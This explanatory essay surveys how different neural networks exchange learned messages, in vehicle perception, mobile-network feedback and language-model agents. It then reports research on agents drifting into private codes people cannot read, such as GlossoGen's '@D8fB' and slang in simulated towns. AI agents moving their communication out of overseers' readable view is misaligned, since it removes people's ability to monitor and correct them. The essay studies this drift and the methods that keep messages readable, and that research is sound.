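A car's sensors can't detect a pedestrian behind a parked lorry, but another car's sensors might. The second car could send its raw sensor data, which takes a lot of bandwidth, or a list of the objects it has detected, which leaves out detail. Many researchers prefer to send features, the numbers a neural network computes partway through detection, usually arranged in a grid that represents the road from above.

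This works well if every vehicle runs the same network. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Multi-Agent Perception*, tested vehicles whose networks differed in simulated traffic. The receiving car used a laser-scanner (lidar) network called PointPillar, and the other vehicles used either a differently configured PointPillar or another network, SECOND. The feature grids can differ in resolution and in how many numbers each cell holds, and their patterns can be reversed. For example, objects had low values in PointPillar's grid and high values in the grid of a third network, VoxelNet.

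The table gives detection accuracy as average precision, in per cent. A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least 70 per cent of the total space they cover.

| What the car receives | Same network | Different PointPillar | SECOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.2 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Lists of detected objects | 60.2 | 51.7 | 52.8 |
| Features, unadapted | 71.2 | 26.7 | 34.5 |
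| Features, after further training of the receiver | 71.2 | 48.6 | 64.8 |
| Features, through an adapter (MPDA) | 73.4 | 57.6 | 73.3 |

Unadapted features from an unfamiliar network made detection worse than receiving no message. The MPDA adapter runs in the receiving car. It resizes the incoming feature grid, then rewrites it by comparing it with the car's own features. During training, a classifier learns to distinguish the two sets of features, while the adapter is trained to make them harder to distinguish and to improve detection.

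MPDA recovered about 70 per cent of the loss with the different PointPillar and all of it with SECOND. The full recovery with SECOND is probably partly due to SECOND being the better detector, since vehicles that all used it scored 77.0. With the different PointPillar, the adapter scored only six points higher than sending lists of objects. The test was demanding in that the other vehicles used versions of their networks that the adapter had not been trained with, but it also assumed exact positions and no delay.

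MPDA works pairwise, whereas *An Extensible Framework for Open Heterogeneous Collaborative Perception* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HEAL, which uses a common feature space. A first group of identical vehicles trains together, which sets the format of their features. A maker that wants to join receives a copy of the group's fusion module, which combines features from several vehicles, and its detection head, which turns the combined features into bounding boxes. The maker freezes both and trains its own encoder until the frozen parts detect objects correctly from its features. It can do this alone, using its own recordings.

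Lu and colleagues began with one lidar car and added three vehicles of other types, two with cameras and one with a different lidar system. With their method, HEAL, accuracy rose from 60.6 per cent for the first car alone to 81.3 per cent. Sharing lists of objects gave 68.5 per cent, and the best method that retrained all the vehicles together gave 75.5 per cent. Without its alignment step, HEAL scored 66.2 per cent. HEAL trained 7 million parameters to add the last vehicle, compared with 83 million for the best joint method.

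HEAL's advantage was less consistent on real recordings from a car and a roadside unit, scored with a looser overlap threshold of 50 per cent. When both had lidar, HEAL scored 77.0 per cent and the best alternative scored 70.9. When the second had only a camera, HEAL led by less than half a percentage point.

HEAL retrains the newcomer's encoder. According to *PEARL* (2026), another framework for mixed vehicles, retraining can make a vehicle worse at perceiving on its own, and vehicles with the same architecture still produce mismatched features if their training data differed. *Faster-HEAL* (2026) keeps the newcomer's model unchanged and trains a small interpreter to translate its features.

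STAMP, from Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP*, also leaves every vehicle's network alone. A reference network trains first, and its features define the common space. Each vehicle i then gets an adapter φᵢ, which converts its features Fᵢ for sending, and a reverter ψᵢ, which converts incoming messages to its own format. When vehicle i sends to vehicle j, the receiver ends up with

ψⱼ(φᵢ(Fᵢ))

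To train φᵢ, the designers run the vehicle's network and the reference network on the same scenes and reduce the distance between the converted features and the reference features. A camera and a lidar scanner capture different things, so an exact match may be impossible. The designers therefore also train φᵢ so that the reference network's later stages reach the right answer from the converted features. They train the reverter the same way in the other direction.

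For each added vehicle, STAMP needed about one megabyte of extra storage and 2.36 hours of training on a graphics processor, compared with 17.07 hours for existing methods. Gao and colleagues report that it was at least as accurate as earlier methods in simulation and on real recordings. It also works between vehicles whose networks do different jobs, such as detecting objects and labelling areas of road.

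### A phone's encoder and another company's decoder

A base station with many antennas can aim its signal at a phone, but first it needs to know how the radio channel changes the signal on the way. The phone measures this channel state information, H, and reports it. The full measurement is large, so a learned encoder E in the phone compresses it to a short message s, and a learned decoder D in the base station reconstructs it:

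s = E(H), Ĥ = D(s)

Engineers call this a two-sided model. It is a signalling game in which one company usually makes the sender and another the receiver.

3GPP, the partnership that writes the technical standards for mobile networks, studied three ways for the two companies to train such a model. *Contrastive Predictive Coding with Compression for Enhanced Channel State Feedback* (2026) summarises them:

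- **Type 1:** One side trains both halves, and the halves then go to the phone and the base station.
- **Type 2:** The two sides train together. Each keeps its own half, and they exchange intermediate features, activations or gradients.
- **Type 3:** Each side trains its own model separately.

Type 1 is ordinary central control, and Type 2 is close to DIAL, with the error signal passing between companies. Most research still uses Type 1 because it is simple, though more studies have begun to explore Type 3. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) reports that 3GPP gave Type 2 low priority and concentrated on Type 3 and its variants.

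When a phone maker and a network maker train separately, each needs a substitute for the other's model. One option is for the phone maker to train its encoder with a fixed reference decoder, and for the network maker to train its decoder with a fixed reference encoder. Another is a shared dataset that pairs each channel measurement with the message that should represent it. *A Tale of Two Mobile Generations* (2025) lists a third option, in which companies exchange the parameters of an encoder with a standard structure.

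An encoder and a decoder trained separately with the same reference model may still fail to work together. Suppose the reference decoder interprets both 00 and 01 as the same channel, but the reference encoder only sends 00. A phone maker's encoder could learn to send 01 and work perfectly with the reference decoder. But the network maker's decoder, trained only on the reference encoder's messages, would have had no training on 01. A shared dataset avoids this problem for the cases it covers because it specifies which message the phone's encoder should send.

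*Demonstrating Interoperable Channel State Feedback Compression with Machine Learning* (2025) reports clear practical benefits from learned compression with interoperable models. In its method, phone makers share training datasets with the network maker.

The standard has moved slowly. 3GPP, which issues its specifications in numbered releases, identified the problem of training across companies in its Release 18 study. *Industrial Viewpoints on RAN Technologies for 6G* (2025) explains that the study continued in Release 19 to find a better balance between performance and complexity. In the same release, 3GPP specified how networks should support AI for aiming beams, finding a device's position and predicting the channel. It then approved work on a specification for learned compression in Release 20, covering compression across space and frequency but not time. In mid-2025, both reference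 models and shared datasets were still under discussion.

### Language models that exchange internal states

Language models normally communicate in text, which any other model can read. But the sender has to write its message one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the receiver has to process it again. In *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of alternatives to text, Liu (2026) calculates that a token carries at most about 15 to 17 bits, while the hidden state that produces it has room for more than 40,000. Much of that room may hold nothing useful to another model, so researchers have to test whether sending the hidden state helps.

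Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Wormhole*, used models that accept both text and images. Such a model turns an image into a series of vectors and reads them alongside the text, so it already has an input for continuous numbers. The Vision Wormhole writes another model's message there in five steps:

1. The sender "thinks" without writing, by repeatedly feeding its hidden state back in as input.
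2. Its encoder compresses the resulting states into 1,026 vectors of 512 numbers each.
3. A linear map with an offset converts these into the coordinates of one model chosen as the reference.
4. Another such map converts them into the receiver's coordinates.
5. The receiver's decoder writes the result into the input reserved for images.

Each model has an encoder and decoder, together called a codec, which train with that model alone. The model processes a short text normally, then processes the same text through its codec and image input. Training adjusts the codec until the model's internal state and next-token predictions match in both cases. The language models don't change.

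Because the codecs train separately, their coordinates don't match. Liu and colleagues give every model the same 300 "anchor" texts and compare the encoded messages. If Uᵢ(m) is model i's encoding of text m and Uᵣ(m) is the reference model's, they choose the matrix W and offset b that minimise

Σₘ ‖Uᵢ(m)W + b − Uᵣ(m)‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first part measures how far the converted messages are from the reference ones, and the second discourages extreme values in W. This is the ball-and-cube calculation with many more numbers, and it has an exact solution. Six models need 6 codecs and 10 maps, two for each model except the reference.

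The experiments used four small models, with 1.6 to 4 billion parameters, in six teams. A planner, a critic and a refiner each passed on a message, and a fourth agent wrote the answer. Across nine tests of reasoning and programming, the teams were on average 6.0 percentage points more accurate than when they exchanged text, and they worked 1.69 times as fast. Both accuracy and speed improved in 36 of the 54 combinations of team and test.

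Text sometimes did better than the Vision Wormhole. A team of Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen scored 80.8 per cent on school mathematics problems with text and 76.2 per cent with the Vision Wormhole. On medical questions, the team scored 53.3 per cent with text and 48.0 per cent with the Vision Wormhole. In another test, Gemma had to pass a stored fact to a copy of itself. With no distracting facts, text succeeded every time and the Vision Wormhole 89 per cent of the time, but with 64 distracting facts and a limit on the length of the text, text succeeded 3 per cent of the time and the Vision Wormhole 27 per cent.

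A control experiment suggests that the messages carry content between models. Liu and colleagues measured how far the receiver's predictions after a message diverged from its predictions after the original text. From Gemma to Qwen, the divergence was 0.227 with the proper map and 0.464 with a map fitted to mismatched texts. From Qwen to Gemma, the figures were 1.864 and 5.408, so transfer was much less faithful in that direction.

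In the main tests, the agent that wrote the answer also had the question, so part of the gain could come from not having to read a weak partner's text. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested receivers separately with and without the question. Their adapters convert the key-value cache, the numbers a language model stores for each token so it can refer back to what it has read.

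An adapter first removes the position markings from the sender's cache. It then matches each of the receiver's layers with a sender layer at a similar relative depth, uses small networks to convert the stored numbers, and adds position markings in the receiver's format. In the first phase of training, both models read the same text, and the adapter learns to turn the sender's cache into the one the receiver would have produced. In the second, the adapter trains on worked answers to questions, with the question sometimes visible to the receiver and sometimes not.

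Chen and colleagues trained adapters for all six directions between Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, and for one direction between model families, from Mistral-7B to Qwen3-4B. The table gives accuracy in per cent when Qwen3-4B could see the question itself. The researchers trained the adapters on the first three kinds of problem but not the last three.

| Test | Qwen3-4B alone | Text from Qwen3-8B | Cache from Qwen3-8B | Text from Mistral | Cache from Mistral |
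|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.4 | 89.4 | 91.8 | 72.3 | 90.4 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 44.2 | 63.2 | 83.4 | 46.2 | 79.6 |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 89.2 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 78.3 | 91.3 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 65.0 | 79.4 | 77.9 | 66.0 | 74.5 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 47.7 | 66.5 | 66.3 | 54.2 | 62.0 |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 88.0 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 75.2 | 83.8 |

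The cache beat text on familiar kinds of problems for all six Qwen3 pairs. Results on unfamiliar kinds were mixed, and text did better on general knowledge for every pair and on medicine for five of the six. This suggests that some of the gain came from training on the tasks rather than from the sender's message, since the receiver working alone had no such training.

When the receiver couldn't see the question, it still scored 91.4 per cent on school mathematics with the cache from Qwen3-8B, compared with 28.0 per cent with text, so the adapter does transmit the problem. But the comparison overstates the adapter's advantage over text, because a sender could have forwarded the question word for word, and Qwen3-4B solves 82.4 per cent of these problems unaided. For Mistral, with the question hidden, the cache did better on the three familiar tests and text did better on the other three.

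Chen and colleagues estimate that the cache messages were also much larger than text, at about 27 to 30 megabytes per example compared with 3 to 4 kilobytes. Sending one at 100 megabits per second would take more than two seconds. They estimate that using the cache takes less computation than using text, but they leave out transmission.

### What the parties share, and what an update breaks

Each of these methods requires a company to share something, but none requires it to publish its whole system. The right-hand column follows from how the methods work, not from test results.

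| Method | What the parties share | What happens when one system changes |
|---|---|---|
| MPDA | Features from the other maker's vehicles, in labelled scenes | Each receiving maker may have to retrain its adapter |
| HEAL | The first group's fusion module and detection head | The changed vehicle retrains its encoder |
| STAMP | A reference network and scenes to run it on | The changed vehicle retrains its adapter and reverter |
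| 3GPP reference model | A fixed encoder and decoder | The company retrains its half with the same reference |
| 3GPP shared dataset | Channel measurements paired with messages | The company retrains its half on the same data |
| Vision Wormhole | Anchor texts and the reference model's encodings of them | The owner retrains one codec and refits its two maps |
| Cache adapters | The sender's caches for the training texts, plus access to the receiver's network | Every adapter to or from that model needs retraining |

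With a common space, only the owner of the updated system has to adapt, as long as the reference stays the same. If the reference changes, everyone has to adapt again. With pairwise adapters, one company's update creates work for all its partners. Updates can also cause mismatches within a single company because, as Xu and colleagues note, its vehicles may run different software versions.

An update can do damage without anyone noticing, because the new messages may have the same size and format as the old ones. In the vehicle results, mismatched features lowered accuracy from 40.2 per cent to as little as 26.7 per cent. To address this, 3GPP gives reference models and datasets identifiers, so that a base station can determine which decoder goes with a phone's encoder. The Release 20 work also covers procedures for switching models and falling back when necessary.

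Access is a bigger obstacle for language models. Liu's survey notes that these methods need access to the internals of both models, which is routine only for models with published weights. A company that offers its model only through a text interface would have to run the adapter itself. The survey recommends text for communication between organisations and for any exchange that people need to oversee.

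### Is this central control again?

One could object that adapters only shift control to whoever chooses the reference, since everyone else has to fit in with it. In HEAL, the common space comes from the first group of vehicles. *HeteroPROMPT* (2026), which protects the privacy of newcomers' models, follows HEAL in building the space around one vehicle's model. The maker of that vehicle would decide which information the format preserves. For example, a space trained only to locate cars need not preserve the colour of a traffic light, even if another maker could use it.

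The experiments don't settle the objection either. In the vehicle and language-model studies, one research team selected all the systems, trained all the adapters and had access to everything. The studies show that adapters can connect different networks, but not that competing companies could agree on the arrangements.

Still, a common reference requires much less coordination than central control. With STAMP or a 3GPP reference model, each company keeps its own network and trains it privately, but the companies have to agree on the message format and on examples of what the messages mean. They need some agreement of this kind because, without paired examples, they couldn't tell the right adapter from one that swaps balls and cubes.

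*GT-Space* (2026) uses the true positions and types of the objects in a scene as the reference, instead of one company's model. Each vehicle needs a single adapter to convert its features into the common space built from this information. Any maker with accurately labelled scenes could check its adapter against the same facts. Someone must still choose the labels and publish the network that encodes them, but this is closer to setting a standard than to training a competitor's system.

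Two proposals for mobile networks avoid matched models. In *Large and Small Model Collaboration for Air Interface* (2025), the phone compresses its measurement by multiplying it by a random matrix. The base station approximately reverses this, then improves the result with a neural network. Only the base station's side is learned, so the two companies need to share only the matrix. In *Study on Downlink CSI compression* (2025), the phone computes a new compression for each measurement with principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, and sends the matrix needed to undo it along with the data. The matrix takes up part of each message, but neither side needs any information about the other's model.

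The objection is stronger for cache adapters, because each new pair of models needs its own adapter, trained with access to both. Every learned adapter also has to be trained before the systems meet. *PEARL* describes traffic in which several vehicles may join and leave at once, which leaves no time to train an adapter. A car whose maker never prepared one could still send a list of detected objects, because the meaning of a box on a map doesn't depend on either car's neural network.

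## Why people cannot follow learned codes

An adapter can convert one network's numbers into a form that another network accepts, but it cannot connect to a person. Someone who joins a team of agents has to read their messages and write messages the agents will act on. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), a post about experiments with language models, calls this interoperability, meaning that a person can step in for an agent when needed.

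People often cannot follow codes that agents invent from nothing, sometimes even with a dictionary. Agents that begin with English can also become impossible to follow, because their English changes.

### A table to memorise

Someone who knows the words "red", "blue", "ball" and "cube" can understand "blue cube" without having heard it before. A code that builds messages from reusable parts in this way is called compositional. With two colours and two shapes, a third of the perfect codes were regular in this sense, but the proportion collapses as the task grows. Take objects with a shape, a colour and a style, each with four possible values. That makes 64 objects. If a message is three symbols long and each symbol comes from an alphabet of four, there are also 64 messages, and the number of perfect codes is

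64! ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸⁹

A regular code has to settle which position stands for which attribute, and then which symbol stands for which value of each attribute:

3! × 4! × 4! × 4! = 82,944

All of these codes earn full reward. Training is more likely to produce some of them than others, but the reward does not favour the 82,944 that a person could learn easily.

*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) reports this problem with the same 64 objects. One agent saw an object, and the other had two questions to find out two of its attributes, such as colour and shape. Each question and each answer was a single symbol. The agents earned almost perfect reward in training. But when both had 64 symbols to choose from, the answering agent could give each object its own symbol and ignore the question. In that setting, the pair got both attributes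 right for only about a quarter of new attribute combinations.

The researchers then prevented this shortcut by cutting the questioner's vocabulary to three symbols and the answerer's to four, and by removing the answerer's memory between rounds. With four symbols, the answerer could not name a whole object in one answer, and without memory it could not spread the name over two, so it had to respond to the question. Accuracy on new combinations rose to about three-quarters. A person taking the questioner's place would now have to learn 12 meanings (four answers to each of three questions) instead of a table of 64.

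Kottur and colleagues wrote partly in reply to reports that agents were developing human-interpretable language without human supervision. Later work has found more structure in some settings. *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) describes agents in a foraging game whose codes share several hallmark features of natural language. But one of those features is arbitrariness, so a person still has to learn what the parts of even a well-structured code mean.

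### Symbols for things people do not notice

A dictionary helps only if its entries describe something the reader can recognise. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, examined agents that played the signalling game with photographs. The two agents' internal representations of the images matched each other almost perfectly, but they did not capture what kinds of object the photographs showed, such as dogs or chairs. Agents trained on photographs could even play the game with images of random noise, which contain no objects.

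*The emergence of visual semantics through communication games* (2021) suggests how agents can identify a target image without representing any objects in it. A message can work like a hash, a short code computed from raw data, perhaps from individual pixels. One symbol might record whether the top left corner is brighter than the bottom right. Fourteen independent yes-or-no facts of this kind, each true of half of all images, give 16,384 patterns. In a game with 128 candidate photographs, the chance that any of the other 127 has the same pattern as the target is below 1 per cent, so the agents can succeed almost every time.

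A person acting as the receiver would have to compare the brightness of corners, and a full dictionary of the code would not make that easier. The problem gets worse when the code relies on sensors that people don't have.

Invented codes can be made easier to interpret. Zhang (2026), in *Science and Technology Daily*, reports on a project at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and the University of Namur in which agents made up words and adjusted them according to whether communication succeeded. The agents developed shared vocabularies for 37 datasets, including the chemistry of wines, measurements of distant planets, and pictures of birds and faces. Each word is tied to a typical example of its concept, which people can trace back to the sensor data. The researchers chose a word-learning method that keeps this link, so an analyst can look up what a message was about, although this is slower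 than taking part in the conversation.

### Long messages for common meanings

In human languages, common words such as "the" and "is" tend to be short, which saves speakers effort. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) found that neural network agents instead gave the most frequent inputs the longest messages, and that messages in general were close to the maximum length.

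Unlike the agents whose signals used energy, these agents lost no reward for sending more symbols, so a code with long messages for common meanings scored as well as one with short messages. Longer messages also appear to be easier for the receiver to tell apart, so the only remaining pressure favoured length. When Chaabouni and colleagues penalised the sender for each symbol, the agents used shorter messages for common meanings, as people do.

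Human language reflects a compromise between a speaker who wants to be brief and a listener who needs enough information to understand. Chaabouni's agents faced no such compromise, because longer messages took the speaker no extra effort. Agents that begin with English have a problem on the listener's side, because their messages can become too short or too strange for anyone but their partner to understand.

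### How English drifts

Giving agents human language at the start looks like an obvious way to avoid all this. The trouble begins when further training rewards only success at the task. Let P(a|m) be the probability that the partner does a after receiving message m, and let r(a) be the reward that follows. The sender's expected reward for m is

R(m) = Σₐ P(a|m) r(a)

This formula doesn't refer to English, so if the partner reacts to "ball ball" exactly as it does to "I would like two balls", both messages get the same reward.

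A partner that never changes limits to some extent how far the sender can shift the meanings of its words, because a message the partner can't interpret usually lowers the reward. This constraint weakens when both agents learn. The sender can change a word's meaning slightly and the receiver can adjust, leaving their reward the same as before. These small changes add up, which is called language drift. Agents can drift away from English simply because their reward doesn't favor keeping it.

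*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, from Facebook's AI laboratory. Two agents had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each had its own private values for the items. The agents first learned to imitate negotiations between people. Further training rewarded them for the value of the items they secured, which made them much better negotiators. But when the researchers updated both agents at once, the dialogue moved away from human language, so they kept one agent fixed while the other learned.

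SmarterArticles' blog post *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) explains that Facebook's agents had no incentive to keep to grammatical English, so their messages turned into repetitive strings that still scored well. The researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, so they changed the training. The episode became famous through less accurate accounts. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) presented the drift as a discovery that showed how little people know about the way such systems think, and later stories wrongly claimed that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm.

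### Denser English from language models

Large language models go through a similar sequence. They first learn from human text, and then developers train them further, increasingly by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming. This training rewards a correct answer whether or not the explanation is clear.

In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for effects on the models' English. They collected 120 casual conversations, 45 programming sessions and 980 school essays from 14 models, though not every model did every task. They measured features that earlier research had linked to reading difficulty.

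| Feature | Example from a model's text |
|---|---|
| Lifeless subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Relative clause with "that" left out | "a first name he'd never hear anyone use" |
| Related words far apart | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" |
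| Rare combinations of words | "verified red against the original" |

One comparison set the models' writing against similar human writing: film subtitles for the conversations, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for programming, and highly graded student essays. All nine of the newer models used rare word combinations more often than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things. Most also put related words further apart, strung more nouns together and, in conversation, left out "that" more often.

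For the other comparison, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back. This roughly preserves the meaning but changes the wording, so if a feature becomes rarer, the model could have said the same thing without it. Most features became rarer, especially in conversation and programming. The essays changed less, perhaps because the models wrote them in a single turn.

Translation pushes any text towards common phrasing, so some of this difference would probably appear with human writing too. But translation is unlikely to explain all of it, because the text of the older Llama models and of the basic version of Olmo, an open model, hardly changed. Within the Olmo family, the effect grew from the basic version to the one trained to follow instructions, and again to the one trained to reason, which points to the later stages of training as a cause.

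Newer models' writing isn't always harder to read. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons of difficult features, and in eight of them the 95 per cent confidence intervals did not overlap. The study covers only English and a few topics. It counts features that tend to slow readers down and does not measure how well people understood these texts.

A separate experiment tested one possible cause. Clark and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. In outline, training maximised

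correctness − λ × length − β × (distance from the original model's language)

Each event had two correct wordings, and one was usually shorter, for example because it left out an optional "that". People use both, but they are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

With λ and β both set to zero, the score was the same for every wording. The trained model used the short wording anywhere from never to always, depending on the random seed. This is pure drift, similar to the arbitrary choice of symbols in codes invented from scratch. With any length penalty and β still at zero, all three seeds settled on the short wording almost every time, regardless of context. Setting β to 0.04 made the change more gradual.

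The habit spread to other phrases with an optional "that", which were not part of this training. It spread to only one of four unrelated kinds of phrase, and only when β was zero. The experiment shows that pressure for brevity can change a model's grammar, but it can't show that such pressure produced the style of Claude or GPT, because Clark and colleagues could not observe how those models were trained.

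Some designers deliberately encourage compression. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), several language-model agents invent compact notations for reasoning, and the method keeps the notations that give correct answers in fewer tokens, whether or not people can read them.

### From a full sentence to "@D8fB"

The dense style that Clark and colleagues measured is still English. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) found conditions in which language-model agents stop using English altogether.

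The main scenario concerns a Veyru, a cube-shaped alien that gives off sounds and colours and has fallen dangerously ill on Earth. One agent is with the patient but knows nothing about Veyru medicine. Another plays a doctor who knows the medicine but is on the telephone and can't see the patient. The first agent has to describe the symptoms and report how the Veyru responds to treatment, so that the doctor can say what to do next. The patient gets worse if they take too long. The platform also includes a spot-the-difference game, in which agents again developed their own language under pressure.

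The agents begin in ordinary English and repeat the task over many rounds. *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026), a news report on the experiments, describes an instruction that started as a full sentence and shrank to "@D8fB" after several rounds. The other agent understood and acted on it. Nobody had told the agents to encode their messages, and they had nothing to gain by hiding them.

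New codes arose only when the agents were under pressure to communicate efficiently and had a postmortem between rounds, where they could discuss what had happened and agree on conventions. The agents also had to run on the most capable current models. Weaker models could not invent a code, but they could learn an existing one just by seeing it in use.

The debriefing probably matters because it removes a problem that held up the earliest learned codes, in which neither agent could learn to use a signal until the other already did. Two language models can agree in English that a certain string will mean a certain treatment from then on, even though the resulting code no longer resembles English.

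The new languages were compositional, and agents could combine their parts to form new words. People still could not understand the languages, even though they had the kind of structure that the first codes of Kottur and colleagues lacked.

A code that is easy for a model to learn is not necessarily human-like. In *Searching for Structure* (2024), language models learned artificial languages and used them in a signalling game. The paper reports that passing a language from one generation of agents to the next made it easier to learn, but could also leave it with a degenerate vocabulary unlike that of any human language.

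### Private without joint training

In the older experiments, a designer adjusted both agents' networks together until the agents shared a code. The GlossoGen agents ran on existing language models, agreed on some conventions in conversation and picked up others from use. If their weights stayed the same throughout, as this implies, then a code can become private without joint training. Repeated success with the same partners is enough, provided no outsider has to understand the messages.

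So a common starting language may not keep two teams of agents able to understand each other. Both might begin with English and even run on the same model. They could exchange members without difficulty on the first day, but after many rounds apart, each team could have its own abbreviations. There are 62⁴, or nearly 15 million, strings of four letters and digits, counting capitals separately. Two teams wouldn't choose strings at random, since similar models have similar habits, but they would have little reason to choose the same one for the same instruction. The programs that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 wrote for *Overcooked* did very well with strangers, but those models had been told to look for choices a stranger would make. Agents that deal only with familiar partners are not told to do this and don't need to.

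People can also settle on shared conventions without a leader. *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a 2015 experiment in which pairs of people named a face and earned a reward if their names matched. The players kept changing partners, and nobody could see what the whole group was doing. One name took over in groups where everyone mixed, but local names could survive in groups with more limited contact. Baronchelli's team later found that language-model agents also form shared conventions this way.

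When a human newcomer to such a group looks confused, the others usually notice and explain in ordinary words. An agent gets no such signal from a partner that already understands "@D8fB". Several methods for keeping messages readable therefore try to add a listener that can fail to understand, and whose failure hurts the team's performance.

### Slang in simulated towns

In September 2026, the New York company Emergence published a less controlled experiment. *AI agents invent their own language to shut humans out* (Fernández de Lis, 2026) reports that the company ran eight simulated towns with ten agents each for 16 days. Seven towns each used a single language model, and the eighth used a mixture. Within days, the researchers could not understand about 55 per cent of messages in the Gemini town, 50 per cent in the GPT town and more than 40 per cent in the Claude town. In the Qwen and Mistral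 towns, the share stayed below 5 per cent almost throughout.

Some of the expressions are clear once someone explains them. In the GPT town, "clean null" meant a verified absence of a signal, which counted as evidence. Claude agents used "name-first" to mean taking responsibility for a claim by putting one's name to it.

The headline about shutting humans out goes beyond the evidence. Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown these agents inventing an entirely new language or deliberately hiding their conversations. Some messages were compressed, and some relied on metaphors that had spread through the town. Others used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything and may have meant nothing. Emergence ran each town only once, so the differences between models could be due to chance. When SmarterArticles reviewed the project that month, the company had not yet released the full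 transcripts, and outsiders could not check the percentages.

Mixing models may slow the growth of slang. *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) summarises an analysis by linguists who found less slang where agents from different models took part. Agents in the mixed town still used "cold read" 1,472 times to mean an independent check, so even agents built by competing companies can develop a common jargon if they talk to each other for long enough.

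## Keeping messages readable, and tests with people

Task reward alone gives agents no reason to keep to ordinary English. Designers can encourage it by training agents on human examples, penalising odd English, or limiting agents to sentences that a language model has written. These measures can make messages look more like ordinary English, but only tests with people can show whether people understand the messages.

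### Adding a language term

The usual recipe is to train agents to minimise

L = L_task + λ × L_language

L_task is low when the agents succeed at the task, L_language is low when their messages resemble human ones, and λ sets how much the resemblance counts. Suppose the training data contain a picture u with a human caption made up of the words c₁, c₂ and so on. A common choice is

L_language = −Σᵢ log p(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁, u)

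This is small if the agent would have given each word of the caption a high probability.

If English and a private code do equally well at the task, any λ above zero favours English, but the private code may do better. Suppose the private code has a task loss of 0.05 and a language loss of 0.30, while English has a loss of 0.10 on both. The totals are 0.05 + 0.30λ and 0.10 + 0.10λ, so English has the lower total only if λ is above 0.25. The designer then accepts a worse task score in exchange for messages people can read.

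### Why human examples come first

Many researchers let agents invent a code and hoped to translate it into human language later. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, tested whether that order makes sense. In one game, a listener had to reconstruct an object's six properties from six words of an artificial language. In the other, it had to use an English description to pick one photograph out of ten. The aim was to train a listener that could work with an expert speaker of the target language.

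In both games, agents did best when they learned from all the available examples before self-play began. To see why, suppose the target language uses word 1 for red, 2 for blue and 3 for green, and the only example covers word 1. Agents that start with self-play might settle on 1 for blue, 2 for red and 3 for green. The example then teaches the listener that 1 means red, so 1 and 2 both mean red and no word means blue. Agents that start with the example already know that 1 means red, so self-play gives the other two words to the other two colours. It may assign them the wrong way round, but the code works and doesn't contradict the example.

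Lowe and colleagues also tested the opposite order under conditions that favoured it. They created 50 artificial codes with the same regular structure as the target language, differing only in labels and word order. An agent that first learned from these codes still needed three times as many examples to reach 95 per cent accuracy.

In the photograph game, alternating between examples and self-play worked better than a single phase of examples followed by self-play, because self-play undid some of the learning. Each round of self-play lowered performance in the target language, and the next round of examples usually raised it above its previous level. The differences between the alternating schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that the same ranking would hold in other tasks.

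Learning from human examples didn't make separately trained agents interchangeable either. Fifty agents that had learned from the same 10,000 examples interpreted many pictures differently and did slightly better with their own partners.

### Teachers and students

Supervised learning needs a supply of human examples throughout training. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, use human data only at the start. Their method begins with a sender and receiver that have already learned a human language, and repeats five steps:

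1. Copy both agents. The copies are the teachers and the originals are the students.
2. Train the teachers together on task reward for a limited time.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for a set of inputs.
4. Train the student sender briefly to imitate those messages.
5. Train the student receiver to work with the new student sender.

The idea is that a short period of imitation passes on the regular patterns in the teacher's language but not its newest quirks. In most rounds, a separate language model did assign a higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's.

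The main test was a translation game. The sender translated a French caption into English, and the receiver translated the English into German. Only the German affected the reward, so the English could drift. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. In the supervised rows, α is the weight on human examples.

| Training | German (the task) | English (the message) |
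|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 |
| Task reward, sender frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| Task reward only | 27.1 | 14.5 |
| Task reward and human examples, α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 |
| Task reward and human examples, α = 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| Task reward and human examples, α = 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 |

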